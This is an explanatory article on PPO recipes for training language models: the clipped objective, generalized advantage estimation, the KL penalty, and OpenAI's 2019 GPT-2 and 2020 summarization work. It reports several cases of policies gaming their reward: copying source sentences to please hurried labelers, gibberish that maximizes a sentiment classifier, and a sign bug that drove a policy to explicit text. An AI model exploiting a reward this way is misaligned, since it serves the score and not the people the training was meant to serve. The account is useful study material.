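# Proximal policy optimization recipes for language models, from human-feedback fine-tuning to reasoning training

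## How PPO trains a language model

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm. It lets a neural network act, scores the outcome, and adjusts the network to make well-scored behaviour more likely. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI (2017) devised it for Atari games and simulated robots in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. They wanted a method that could learn several times from the same batch of experience and was still simple to program. OpenAI later used PPO to tune language models to human preferences, and other laboratories have since adapted it to train models that reason at length before they answer. A working recipe for text also needs a second network to predict rewards, a formula for dividing credit among the words of a response, and many settings.

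### Text generation as a sequence of actions

A language model writes a response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, software draws one token according to those probabilities, and the process repeats with the longer text. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The policy is the rule that gives each action a probability in each state, so the policy is the language model itself. A rollout is one complete response sampled during training; older papers call it an episode. This mapping has been stable for years, and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) and *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describe it in the same terms.

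Text is an easier setting than robotics in that adding a token to a text always gives the same longer text, whereas a robot's next position depends on physics that the policy does not control. But text is harder in that the reward usually arrives only once, after the last token. The reward may come from a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons to give a finished response a single score. It may instead be a verifiable reward, which comes from a program that checks the final answer or runs tests on the code. Either way, a response of several hundred tokens gets one number, which does not show how much each token contributed to it.

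One way around the difficulty is to treat the whole response as a single action and give all its tokens equal credit. Standard PPO instead treats each token as an action and estimates its credit separately, which accounts for much of the algorithm's complexity.

### The policy gradient and the baseline

The aim of training is to raise the average reward of the responses that the policy writes. In principle that average is a sum over all possible responses, each one's probability times its reward. Nobody can compute such a sum, but training needs only its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the network's parameters raises the average fastest. A piece of calculus makes the gradient accessible: the change in a probability equals the probability times the change in its logarithm. This turns the gradient into an average over responses that the policy itself produces, so a batch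 of samples is enough to estimate it. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and the choice of prompt does not depend on the parameters, so only the token terms remain:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A_t \,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy with parameters $\theta$ gives to token $a_t$ after the text $s_t$. The term $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction that makes this token more likely. The update raises the token's probability when the weight $A_t$ is positive and lowers it when $A_t$ is negative.

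In the simplest version, a 1992 algorithm called REINFORCE, the weight can be just the reward of the whole response. The estimate is then correct on average but very noisy. For example, suppose a policy chooses between two tokens with probability one half each, and the first token earns a reward of 10 and the second 11. Let one parameter, the log-odds of the first token, control the choice. The gradient of the log-probability is then 0.5 for the first token and −0.5 for the second, so a single sample gives an estimate of either 5 or −5.5. The average, −0.25, is correct because the parameter should drop a little to favor the slightly better second token, but each sample is far from it. Subtracting 10.5 from both rewards keeps the average the same and removes the noise, since the first token now gives −0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25 and the second gives 0.5 × −0.5 = −0.25.

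The number subtracted is called a baseline. Subtracting it does not change the average, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one whatever the parameters are. The pushes on those tokens, weighted by probability, therefore cancel exactly, and they still cancel when multiplied by the same number. The baseline only has to be independent of the token being evaluated. It may depend on everything before that token, and a natural choice is the expected reward given the text so far. The weight $A_t$ then becomes the advantage, which is how much better a token turned out than expected. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) states that this choice gives almost the lowest possible variance.

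Variance is the scatter of an estimate from one batch to the next. Bias is an error that remains in the average no matter how many samples are used. Wei and colleagues write the expected squared error of a gradient estimate as the squared bias plus the variance divided by the number of rollouts, so a larger batch reduces the variance but not the bias. They also derive an upper bound on the plain estimator's variance that grows in proportion to response length. Schulman and colleagues (2015) describe bias as "more pernicious" than variance, since a biased method can settle on a poor solution even with unlimited data. Almost every choice about advantages in a PPO recipe trades one of these errors against the other.

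### The probability ratio and the clipped objective

The policy gradient holds for responses sampled from the current policy. Each update changes the policy slightly, so the old samples no longer strictly match it. Sampling long responses is slow, so discarding them after one update would be wasteful. But repeated updates on the same samples with the plain policy gradient often lead to what Schulman and colleagues call "destructively large policy updates" in the PPO paper.

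PPO's remedy begins with the probability ratio. Write $p_t^{\text{new}}$ for the probability that the policy now gives to token $t$ of a response, and $p_t^{\text{old}}$ for the probability it had under the policy that sampled it. The ratio is the first divided by the second:

$$\rho_t = p_t^{\text{new}} \,/\, p_t^{\text{old}}$$

Multiplying the advantage by this ratio corrects for the mismatch: a token that the new policy would write twice as often counts double. The correction becomes unreliable as the two policies move apart, because a few tokens with huge ratios can then dominate the update. So PPO also clips the ratio to a narrow band around 1 and maximizes the average over tokens of

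$$L^{\text{CLIP}}_t = \min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

The setting $\epsilon$ is the width of the band on each side, and the paper suggests 0.2. The formula's effect depends on the sign of the advantage and on whether the ratio has moved above or below the band. The following table shows the results for advantages of 1 and −1 with $\epsilon = 0.2$, which sets the limits at 0.8 and 1.2.

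| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Smaller of the two | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 (clipped) | no further push |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 (unclipped) | pushed up |
| −1 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 (unclipped) | pushed down |
| −1 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 (clipped) | no further push |

In the first row, the token was better than expected and is already 30 percent more likely than before. The objective is flat there, so the gradient is zero and the token contributes nothing more to the update. The same is true in the last row, where earlier steps have already made a bad token much less likely. PPO takes the smaller of the two terms because of the middle rows, where the policy has moved the wrong way and made a good token less likely or a bad one more likely. Updates can easily do this because all tokens share one network,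 so an update for one token shifts the others. Clipping alone would remove the gradient in these cases too. Taking the minimum keeps it, so the next step can correct the mistake. Inside the band, the two terms are equal and PPO behaves like an ordinary policy gradient.

The paper tested the idea on seven simulated robot tasks with three random seeds each, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result found. Clipping with $\epsilon$ at 0.2 scored 0.82, against 0.76 for 0.1 and 0.70 for 0.3. The best version with a penalty on policy change instead of clipping scored 0.74. Without either, the score was −0.39, worse than acting at random, mostly because of a collapse on one task. These results seem to be good evidence that some limit on policy change is necessary. The evidence for ranking the different limits is weaker, because their scores differ by only a few hundredths and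 the tests used small tasks and policies with two hidden layers of 64 units. On 49 Atari games, PPO had the highest average reward over all of training in 30 games, but over the last 100 episodes ACER, a more complicated algorithm, led in 28 and PPO in 19.

Clipping caps how much the objective can gain from a change in the ratio, but it does not limit the ratio itself. Liu (2026), in *The Clipping Function in PPO*, rewrites the objective for a single token as the smaller of $\rho A$ and $A + \epsilon|A|$. For a token with a positive advantage, ratios of 1.2 and 50 therefore give the same objective value when $\epsilon$ is 0.2. In practice, other factors keep the ratio moderate. Every round of updates starts from a ratio of exactly 1, updating the shared network for one token also affects others, and the same token can have a positive advantage in one sample and a negative one in another.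 Some implementations also stop updating on the current batch once the average divergence between the old and new policies passes a threshold, as the code does in OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization*, a page of its Spinning Up teaching material.

### The value network and generalized advantage estimation

The advantage needs an expected reward to compare against, and PPO gets it from a value network, or critic. This network reads the text so far and predicts the reward that the finished response will get. Write $V(s_t)$ for its prediction just before token $t$. The simplest use of these predictions is to see how they change when a token arrives. This is the one-step error:

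$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The reward $r_t$ is zero for every token but the last, apart from the small per-token penalty that most recipes add for drifting from the starting model. Nothing is left to predict after the last token, so the next value is set to zero. The factor $\gamma$ (gamma) discounts later rewards. For a token in the middle of a response, the one-step error is the change in the prediction.

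A one-step error has low variance, because it depends on only one token's worth of chance. But it uses a later prediction in place of the reward that was actually observed, a practice with the name bootstrapping, and if the predictions are wrong the advantages are biased. The opposite approach subtracts $V(s_t)$ from the observed final reward. It is unbiased even with a bad value network, and noisy, since the final reward reflects every chance event in the rest of the response. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015 for control tasks such as walking simulated robots, covers the range in between with one formula:

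$$A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

Implementations compute the advantages backwards from the last token, because each advantage equals that token's error plus $\gamma\lambda$ times the next token's advantage.

A four-token example shows what the setting $\lambda$ (lambda) does. The value network predicts 0.5 before the first token, then 0.6, 0.3 and 0.8 before the next three. The response is correct and earns a reward of 1, and gamma is set to 1. The one-step errors are 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3, 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

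| Token | Value before the token | Advantage, lambda 1 | Advantage, lambda 0.95 | Advantage, lambda 0 (the one-step error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.438 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.356 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

When lambda is 1, the intermediate predictions cancel out of the sum, and each advantage is the final reward minus the prediction at that point. This relies on the outcome, so all four tokens in the successful response become more likely. When lambda is 0, each advantage is only the change in the prediction, which relies completely on the value network.

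With lambda 0, training makes the second token less likely, because the value network's prediction fell from 0.6 to 0.3 when the token appeared. With lambda 1, training makes it more likely. These numbers aren't enough to tell which update is right. If the token was a mistake from which the rest of the response recovered, lambda 0 correctly discourages it and lambda 1 reinforces it. If the token was a sound step that the value network misjudged, lambda 0 wrongly discourages it.

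With lambda at 0.95, GAE takes a weighted average of four estimates for the first token. The estimates that rely on the prediction one, two and three tokens ahead are 0.1, −0.2 and 0.3, and the one that uses the real outcome is 0.5. Their weights are 5, 4.75, 4.5 and 85.7 percent, which gives a total of 0.438. The outcome dominates only because the response is so short. Its weight for the first token shrinks by 5 percent with every token added and is about 0.6 percent in a response of a hundred tokens. At the start of a long text, the average therefore depends almost entirely on predictions, even though a lambda of 0.95 seems to favor the observed reward.

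In the control tasks of the 2015 paper by Schulman and colleagues, lambda values between 0.9 and 0.99 usually worked best. A lambda of 0 did poorly because of its bias, and in one task, where a simulated robot learned to stand up, 0.96 and 1 gave about the same result. The value networks in those tasks had three small hidden layers and learned from a reward at every time step. It is far from obvious that the same range suits a value network that processes text and learns from a single reward at the end.

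Gamma also trades bias against variance, but a gamma below 1 biases the gradient even when the value network is perfect, whereas a lambda below 1 does so only when the network's predictions are off. Nearly all language-model recipes set gamma to 1. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the reward applies to the response as a whole, so there is no principled reason to give early tokens less of it. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, add that a response always ends, so discounting isn't needed to keep the sum of rewards finite. They also note that several implementations still keep gamma slightly below 1 inside GAE to reduce noise.

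The value network learns alongside the policy, by regression. Its loss is the average squared gap between its prediction and a target:

$$L^{V} = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\big(V(s_t) - \hat R_t\big)^2\right], \qquad \hat R_t = A_t + V_{\text{old}}(s_t)$$

$V_{\text{old}}$ stands for the predictions recorded when the response was sampled. With lambda 1, the target at every position is the final reward. In the example all four targets are 1, so the loss is the average of 0.25, 0.16, 0.49 and 0.04, which is 0.235. With lambda 0, the targets are 0.6, 0.3, 0.8 and 1, so the network mostly learns to match its own prediction at the next position. Some implementations also clip the value update, so that moving a prediction more than a set distance from its old value doesn't reduce the loss any further. Shen and colleagues regard this as a stabilizing detail that many implementations omit.

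### The four networks and one training iteration

A standard setup for tuning a language model with human feedback holds four networks in memory, each usually a full language model or close to it.

| Network | What it does | Does this stage change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | writes the responses | yes |
| Value network | predicts the final reward from the text so far | yes |
| Reward model | scores the finished response | no |
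| Reference model | frozen copy of the starting model, for measuring drift | no |

The reward model and the value network both produce a number from a text, but the reward model scores complete responses to supply the reward, while the value network predicts that reward at every token. The value network has to keep training because the policy whose rewards it predicts keeps changing. The reference model is also different from the "old" policy in the probability ratio. The old policy is replaced at every iteration, whereas the reference model normally stays fixed from the start of training and is used only for the KL penalty, which discourages the policy's token probabilities from moving away from the reference model's.

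The starting weights for each network are a design choice. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes one arrangement in which the policy and reference model start from a model already tuned to follow instructions, while the reward model and value network start from a pretrained one. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* instead starts the value network from the reward model. A value head, which is an extra output layer on the policy network, can also replace the separate value network. Because the policy and value function then share parameters, the PPO paper combines the clipped objective with the value loss, weighted by a coefficient. The combined objective can also include a bonus for keeping the policy's choices varied.

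With the networks in place, one iteration of training runs as follows.

1. **Sample.** The policy writes responses to a set of prompts. The software records the probability of each token and the value network's prediction at each position.
2. **Score.** The reward model reads each finished response, and its score becomes the reward of the last token. The reference model supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty, which recipes of this kind subtract from the reward token by token.
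3. **Compute advantages.** GAE turns the rewards and predictions into an advantage and a value target for every token. These numbers then stay fixed until the next iteration.
4. **Update.** The optimizer adjusts the policy with the clipped objective and the value network with the value loss, taking several steps over the same responses.

The updated policy then becomes the old policy, the responses are discarded, and sampling starts again. The order of the third and fourth steps matters. If the value network were trained first and fitted the new responses perfectly, all one-step errors would be zero, as Schulman and colleagues pointed out in 2015, and the policy would have nothing to learn from. The loop in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) avoids this by computing advantages from the current value network, then updating the policy, and updating the value network last.

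The batch is the full set of rollouts from one iteration. The update step splits it into minibatches, each used for a single gradient step. An epoch is one pass through the whole batch, whereas in supervised training it is a pass through the entire dataset. For example, splitting a batch of 256 rollouts into two minibatches of 128 and training for two epochs gives four gradient steps.

Language models are typically trained with far fewer gradient steps per batch than PPO's first applications. For the robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues used minibatches of 64 time steps and 10 epochs, or 320 gradient steps for every 2,048 time steps of experience. For language models, one to four steps per batch are common, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Clipping has less effect with so few steps, because on the first step after sampling the ratio is 1 for every token and the clip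 does nothing, at least if the sampling and training software compute identical probabilities. A recipe with a single step per batch would hardly use clipping.

The main drawback of this arrangement is the value network, which has to be about as capable as the policy to be useful. Shen and colleagues estimate that it roughly doubles the memory and computation that training needs. They also consider it unstable when rewards are sparse or simply right-or-wrong, as they are in most reasoning tasks. Both problems are reasons to use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has no value network and instead compares each response's reward with the average reward of several others to the same prompt.

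## The 2019 recipe: GPT-2 tuned to human preferences

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al.), published by OpenAI in September 2019, describes a PPO recipe for tuning a language model to human judgments. The recipe started from a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained to predict the next token of web text. In two style tasks, the model continued a book excerpt, either in a positive tone or with vivid physical description. In two other tasks, it summarized news articles from the CNN/Daily Mail dataset or Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset.

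### A reward from four-way choices

Workers hired through Scale AI read a prompt with four responses and picked the best. In an earlier version of the project, labelers rated responses from 1 to 10, but their ratings drifted as the policy changed, and two good labelers often used the scale differently.

The reward model was a copy of GPT-2 with a new output layer that gives a single number $r(x, y)$ for a prompt $x$ and response $y$. Training adjusts these numbers so that they predict the labelers' choices. The probability that a labeler picks response $b$ is

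$$P(b) = \frac{e^{r(x, y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x, y_i)}}$$

If one response scores 1 and the other three score 0, the predicted chance that the first is chosen is 2.72 / 5.72, or about 48 percent. Only differences between scores affect this prediction, so the researchers separately normalized the scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the starting model's responses. They trained on the comparisons for a single epoch to avoid overfitting.

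The labels were noisy. Two labelers picked the same response 38 percent of the time on the sentiment task and 46 percent on TL;DR, compared with the 25 percent expected from random picking. Even the researchers agreed with each other only a little over 60 percent of the time.

The researchers collected comparisons in two ways. Offline collection used only responses from the original GPT-2. Online collection kept sampling from the policy as it changed, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times along the way. They gathered labels faster at the start, so three quarters of the additional labels had arrived by the middle of training.

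### The PPO settings

The PPO code came from Baselines, OpenAI's library of reinforcement learning algorithms, and most of its default values stayed in place. The main settings were these:

| Setting | Style tasks | Summarization |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt length | 32 to 64 tokens | up to 500 tokens |
| Response length | 24 tokens | up to 75 tokens |
| Rollouts in total | 2 million | 2 million |
| Rollouts per batch | 1,024 | 512 |
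| Epochs and minibatches | 4 epochs, 1 minibatch each | 4 epochs, 1 minibatch each |
| Learning rate | 1.41 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.07 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Gamma | 1 | 1 |
| Dropout | none | none |
| Control of the KL penalty | target of 10 nats (sentiment) or 6 (description) | fixed beta of 0.1 (CNN/Daily Mail) or 0.03 (TL;DR) |

At four gradient steps per batch, this comes to about 7,800 steps for a style task and 15,600 for summarization. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, would add noise to the probability ratio because a token's probability would vary between passes even without an update.

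The value function was a head on the policy network; OpenAI gave it a separate network in its next recipe. The reward model had its own network from the start. Some details, such as reward whitening, are only in the released code.

A cruder rule for endings gave a fixed reward of −1 to any style continuation with no period between tokens 16 and 24, and to any summary with no line break near the end. The rule made the labelers' work easier, but it could ruin training on other kinds of text. *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, an account of independent experiments with the released code in 2019 and 2020, reports that every sample scored −1 at first because the music notation rarely uses periods.

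### The KL penalty

PPO's clipping discourages large changes within one iteration, but small changes can add up over thousands of iterations. To keep the policy close to its starting point, Ziegler and colleagues adopted an idea that Natasha Jaques and colleagues had used in earlier work, and subtracted a penalty from the reward:

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

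Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\rho$ is the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm is positive when the policy gives the response a higher probability than the reference model does. Its average over responses sampled from the policy is the KL divergence between the two models, measured in nats.

Each token receives its own part of the penalty, and the last token also receives the reward model's score. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), which reproduces the 2019 code, gives an example with the prompt "usually" and the response ", he would". With a beta of 0.15 and a score of 0.4, the rewards are as follows.

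| Token | Log-probability, reference | Log-probability, policy | Difference | Penalty term (−0.15 × difference) | Score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| , | −3.3213 | −3.6528 | −0.3315 | 0.050 | | 0.050 |
| he | −4.9980 | −5.0406 | −0.0426 | 0.006 | | 0.006 |
| would | −3.8690 | −3.2339 | 0.6351 | −0.095 | 0.4 | 0.305 |

The probability of "would" has risen from 2.1 to 3.9 percent, which adds a penalty of 0.095. The comma has become less likely, so it receives a small bonus. Individual tokens can receive such bonuses, but the average penalty over the policy's own responses is never negative. The three rewards add up to 0.361, which is the score of 0.4 minus 0.15 times the total difference of 0.261, as the equation requires. Because gamma is 1, the penalty for "would" also counts in full against the two tokens before it.

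Hugging Face's printed formula omits the minus sign. Taken literally, it would give −0.050, −0.006 and 0.495, rewarding the policy for moving away from the reference model.

Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, rewarding the policy for varied responses. It also keeps the policy's text close to GPT-2's ordinary responses, which the reward model was trained on, because the reward model may give meaningless scores to very different text. In the style tasks, the penalty was also part of the task itself, because labelers judged only the style and the penalty was meant to keep the text coherent and on topic.

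Rewriting the penalty term as $-\beta \log \pi + \beta \log \rho$ separates two of these effects. The first part is the entropy bonus. The second rewards text to which the reference model assigns high probability, which keeps the language natural. An experiment with a product-review classifier as the reward suggests that the second part is essential. Without the penalty, the policy learned to write strings like "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", and adding only an entropy bonus still gave gibberish. Both policies had an average score of about 8, which corresponds to a 99.97 percent chance, according to the classifier, that the text is positive.

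The penalty also determines what the policy would become with unlimited training. The best possible policy has the form

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

With a beta of 0.1, a response that scores one point higher than another gains a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, in relative probability. One point is one standard deviation of the starting model's scores, so the optimum can be very far from GPT-2 even with the penalty. Training stopped short of that optimum. In tests with a 124-million-parameter model and the review classifier, the policy was still well below the estimated optimal reward after 2 million rollouts, though longer training closed most of the gap.

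### Adjusting beta during training

Runs with the same beta but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, the researchers therefore chose a target KL and let a controller adjust beta after each batch:

$$e_t = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\text{KL}_t - \text{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\, e_t)$$

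Suppose the target is 6 nats and the measured KL is 9. The relative error is 0.5, which the clip reduces to 0.2, so beta rises by 2 percent, from 0.15 to 0.153. If the KL stayed that high, beta would double in 35 updates. When the KL is below the target, beta falls and the policy can change more freely. The KL is measured from the starting model, although Hugging Face's description incorrectly says it is measured from the previous policy.

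A target applies to the whole response, so its strictness depends on length. Six nats over 24 tokens is 0.25 nats per token, so the policy typically makes each token it writes about 1.28 times as likely as the reference model does. Over hundreds of tokens, the same target would leave the policy almost no room to change. In the music experiments, where pieces could be 256 tokens long, the original settings seemed to stop exploration. The experimenter therefore raised the target from 6 to 25 nats and cut the starting beta from 0.15 to 0.02.

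Both the penalty and the controller are still in use. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, penalizing KL divergence from a reference model was the most popular way to restrain the policy in human-feedback training as of 2026. PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController* cites the 2019 paper for its design, and verl, a library for reinforcement learning on language models, lets users choose between a fixed and an adaptive beta.

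Later work also supports putting the penalty in the reward rather than directly in the training loss. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared two estimates of the KL in both placements. Of the four combinations, only the 2019 version, the plain log-ratio in the reward, has an unbiased gradient when the responses come from the current policy. An update changes the KL by changing which responses the policy writes and by changing the log-ratio of each given response. The second effect averages to zero because probabilities sum to one. Putting the log-ratio in the reward captures the first effect, while putting it in the loss captures only the second, which adds noise without keeping the policy close to the reference model.

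They also trained two models on mathematics problems with verifiable rewards. With beta at 0.05, the 2019 version of the penalty outperformed the version common in GRPO, which puts a different estimate in the loss. The average relative gain for Qwen2.5-7B was 6 percent on mathematics and 19 percent on out-of-domain science questions. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it was 16 percent on mathematics and 4 percent on science. These runs used a simpler algorithm than PPO, with no value network, so they are evidence about the penalty, not the full recipe.

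### What the tuned models learned

The style tasks needed little data. Labelers preferred the model tuned on 5,000 comparisons collected offline to the untuned one for 88 percent of excerpts on the sentiment task and 86 percent on the description task. Neither using 20,000 comparisons nor collecting them online made a clear difference.

Summarization was harder, and the researchers used 60,000 comparisons, collected online. Labelers preferred the resulting summaries to the original GPT-2's 96 percent of the time on TL;DR and 91 percent on CNN/Daily Mail, and to the human-written reference summaries 96 and 84 percent of the time. But the policy had mostly learned to copy from the source text. The table below combines the copying rates from OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), with the researchers' own check of 30 summaries per dataset.

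| Model | Copied sentences, TL;DR | Copied sentences, CNN/Daily Mail | Accurate, TL;DR | Accurate, CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-2 | 4% | 8% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Supervised training on reference summaries | 3% | 16% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| PPO from untuned GPT-2 | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Supervised training, then PPO | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

Copying whole sentences is an easy way to be accurate, and labelers had instructions to penalize inaccuracy but not copying. The policy copied selectively, though. On CNN/Daily Mail, it reproduced the first three words of an article 78 percent of the time, but only 1 percent when the article began with an uninformative preamble.

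Labelers rejected the reference summaries even though the researchers considered them accurate and better at conveying the overall message. OpenAI's explanation is that labelers wanted to work quickly and could do so by choosing summaries that copied. They even slightly preferred the first three sentences of the text to the tuned model's summaries. PPO seems to have worked as intended, and the weakness was in the judgments it optimized. The researchers blamed data quality, which was hard to monitor when labels had to come back within about 30 minutes, and planned to collect labels in large batches instead. The summarization result is also less secure than the style result, because Hugging Face closely matched the original learning curves on the style tasks but had difficulty reproducing the copying behavior.

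### Two failures in the design and the code

Ziegler and colleagues tried several times to make the policy and the reward model share one network. They hoped this would save computation and keep the reward model strong enough that the policy couldn't exploit it. But they had at most 60,000 comparisons for the reward model and 2 million rollouts for the policy, so the shared network needed many passes over the comparisons to maintain its performance on both tasks, and it overfitted them.

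Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *URPO*, later got one model to serve as both policy and reward model. Their 7-billion-parameter model writes scores for several responses as text, and during GRPO training it is rewarded when its ranking agrees with a known human or AI ranking. It also scores its own responses to open-ended prompts. It reached 44.84 on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, against 42.24 for a baseline with a separate reward model. This design is very different from the shared network of 2019, so the result does not show that the earlier approach could have worked.

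The other failure came from a code change that flipped the sign of the reward during a sentiment run. Normally this would produce incoherent text, because negating the whole modified reward also turns the KL penalty into a bonus for drifting from the original model. But the bug flipped the sign of the penalty as well, which apparently cancelled the first flip for that term. The KL penalty protects fluency whether or not the reward is correct, so the policy maximized negative sentiment while staying close to natural language. Labelers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the policy soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out only when the run had ended. They suggested that any labeler should be able to stop a training run, as workers can stop a Toyota assembly line.

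### Why OpenAI did this work

Ziegler and colleagues said the method mattered for both capability and safety. On capability, they argued that supervised training cannot correct the mistakes a model makes when it continues its own text, and that automatic measures such as ROUGE, which counts word overlap with a reference summary, are poor substitutes for human judgment. In a dialogue, the goal is hard even to define without a human participant.

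The safety argument was about supervising more capable systems in the future. Proposed methods for this require people and models to communicate about complex ideas, which people do in natural language. In debate, for example, models argue before a human judge. Earlier work on learning from human preferences had mostly used simple simulated environments, such as games and robotics tasks. OpenAI also said that learning rewards for language makes it possible to represent criteria such as "don't lie" in training.

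## The 2020 summarization recipe: a separate value network

In 2020 OpenAI returned to the least convincing result of the GPT-2 work, the summaries of Reddit posts. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) kept the outline of the earlier recipe but changed how human choices were gathered, the model the policy started from and, most importantly for later recipes, what the value function was built on. The models were also larger, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, and had the same general design as GPT-3.

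### Labels in batches, and a supervised starting point

To avoid a repeat of 2019, when labelers rewarded copying, Stiennon and colleagues collected labels in large batches instead of during PPO training. After each batch, they retrained the reward model on all the labels so far, froze it, ran PPO against it, and sampled the resulting policy for the next batch. About 80 contractors labeled for an hourly wage, so they gained nothing by rushing. Before seeing a post, the contractors wrote down what they thought each summary meant, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post.

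This seems to have worked. On TL;DR, Ziegler and colleagues had agreed with their labelers less than half the time, and clearly less often than with each other. By 2020 that gap had closed, with labelers agreeing with researchers 77 percent of the time and researchers agreeing with each other 73 percent of the time. The rates themselves aren't comparable across the two years, because labelers in 2020 chose between two summaries instead of four.

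The researchers also dropped the CNN/Daily Mail news articles from training because copying an article's first three sentences was already hard to beat. Labelers had good reason to prefer those sentences to the reference summaries. In the 20 strong-preference cases the researchers examined, 13 reference summaries left out a key point and 10 contained information that was not in the article. The references were website highlights, often written for readers who had already seen the headline.

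PPO now started from a model already trained to summarize by supervised learning. In 2019, supervised training followed by PPO had reduced copying but produced many inaccurate summaries. With the larger 2020 models, PPO added little or no copying. The overlap between summary and post, measured by shared word pairs, fell from 49 to 46 percent after PPO for the 6.7B model and rose from 49 to 53 percent for the 1.3B model.

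With two summaries per comparison, the formula for a labeler's choice becomes:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_0) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,\,y_1) - r(x,\,y_0))}}$$

A summary that scores one point higher than another therefore has a 73 percent chance of being preferred. The researchers shifted the scores so that the reference summaries averaged 0.

### The value function gets its own network

Stiennon and colleagues gave the value function its own transformer, as large as the policy, to keep its updates from "partially destroying the pretrained policy early in training". In the 2019 recipe, the value head shared its layers with the policy, so each update changed those layers both to improve the text and to predict rewards. The head's weights began at zero, according to Hugging Face's study of the 2019 code, so it initially predicted 0 for every text. To improve, it had to learn new weights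 and change the shared layers, which also held what the model knew about writing.

"Learning to summarize from human feedback" compared PPO runs with separate policy and value networks to runs with a shared network, and plotted the reward over training. Separate networks clearly reached a higher reward. The test was fairly narrow because it measured the reward model's score, not human preference. A second network also adds capacity as well as protecting the policy from value-function updates, and the comparison doesn't show which of these helped more.

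The separate value network adds far more memory than the reward model or the reference model does, because it is trained while they stay frozen. These runs stored weights as 32-bit numbers and used the Adam optimizer, which keeps two running averages for every parameter. If the gradients are also 32-bit, a network in training needs 16 bytes per parameter, or about 107 GB for 6.7 billion parameters, before counting intermediate results. A frozen network of the same size needs about 27 GB.

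Keeping the value network separate also let the researchers initialize it with the reward model's weights, which already held some information about what labelers like in a summary. But the reward model had been trained only on complete summaries. When Hugging Face reproduced this recipe in 2024 and computed the reward model's score at every token, the scores before the end were almost always negative. For one summary ending in "leave me alone?", the score was −4.87 after the first token, −1.83 after "alone", 0.24 after the question mark and 0.65 after the end marker.

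A value network copied from that reward model initially predicts the same numbers. The one-step error for the question mark is then 0.24 − (−1.83) = 2.07, which treats the punctuation mark as a large improvement to the summary. The value network has to unlearn this pattern during PPO. It evidently could for short summaries, but *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) and *VAPO* (2025) report that on reasoning thousands of tokens long, the same initialization combined with a lambda of 0.95 made response length collapse.

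### The settings

| Setting | 2019, TL;DR | 2020, 1.3B | 2020, 6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | untuned GPT-2 | supervised summarizer | supervised summarizer |
| Value function | head on the policy | separate network | separate network |
| Response length | up to 75 tokens | under 48 tokens | under 48 tokens |
| Rollouts in total | 2 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| Rollouts per batch | 512 | 512 | 256 |
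| Epochs per batch | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Initial learning rate | 7.07 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 7 × 10⁻⁶ |
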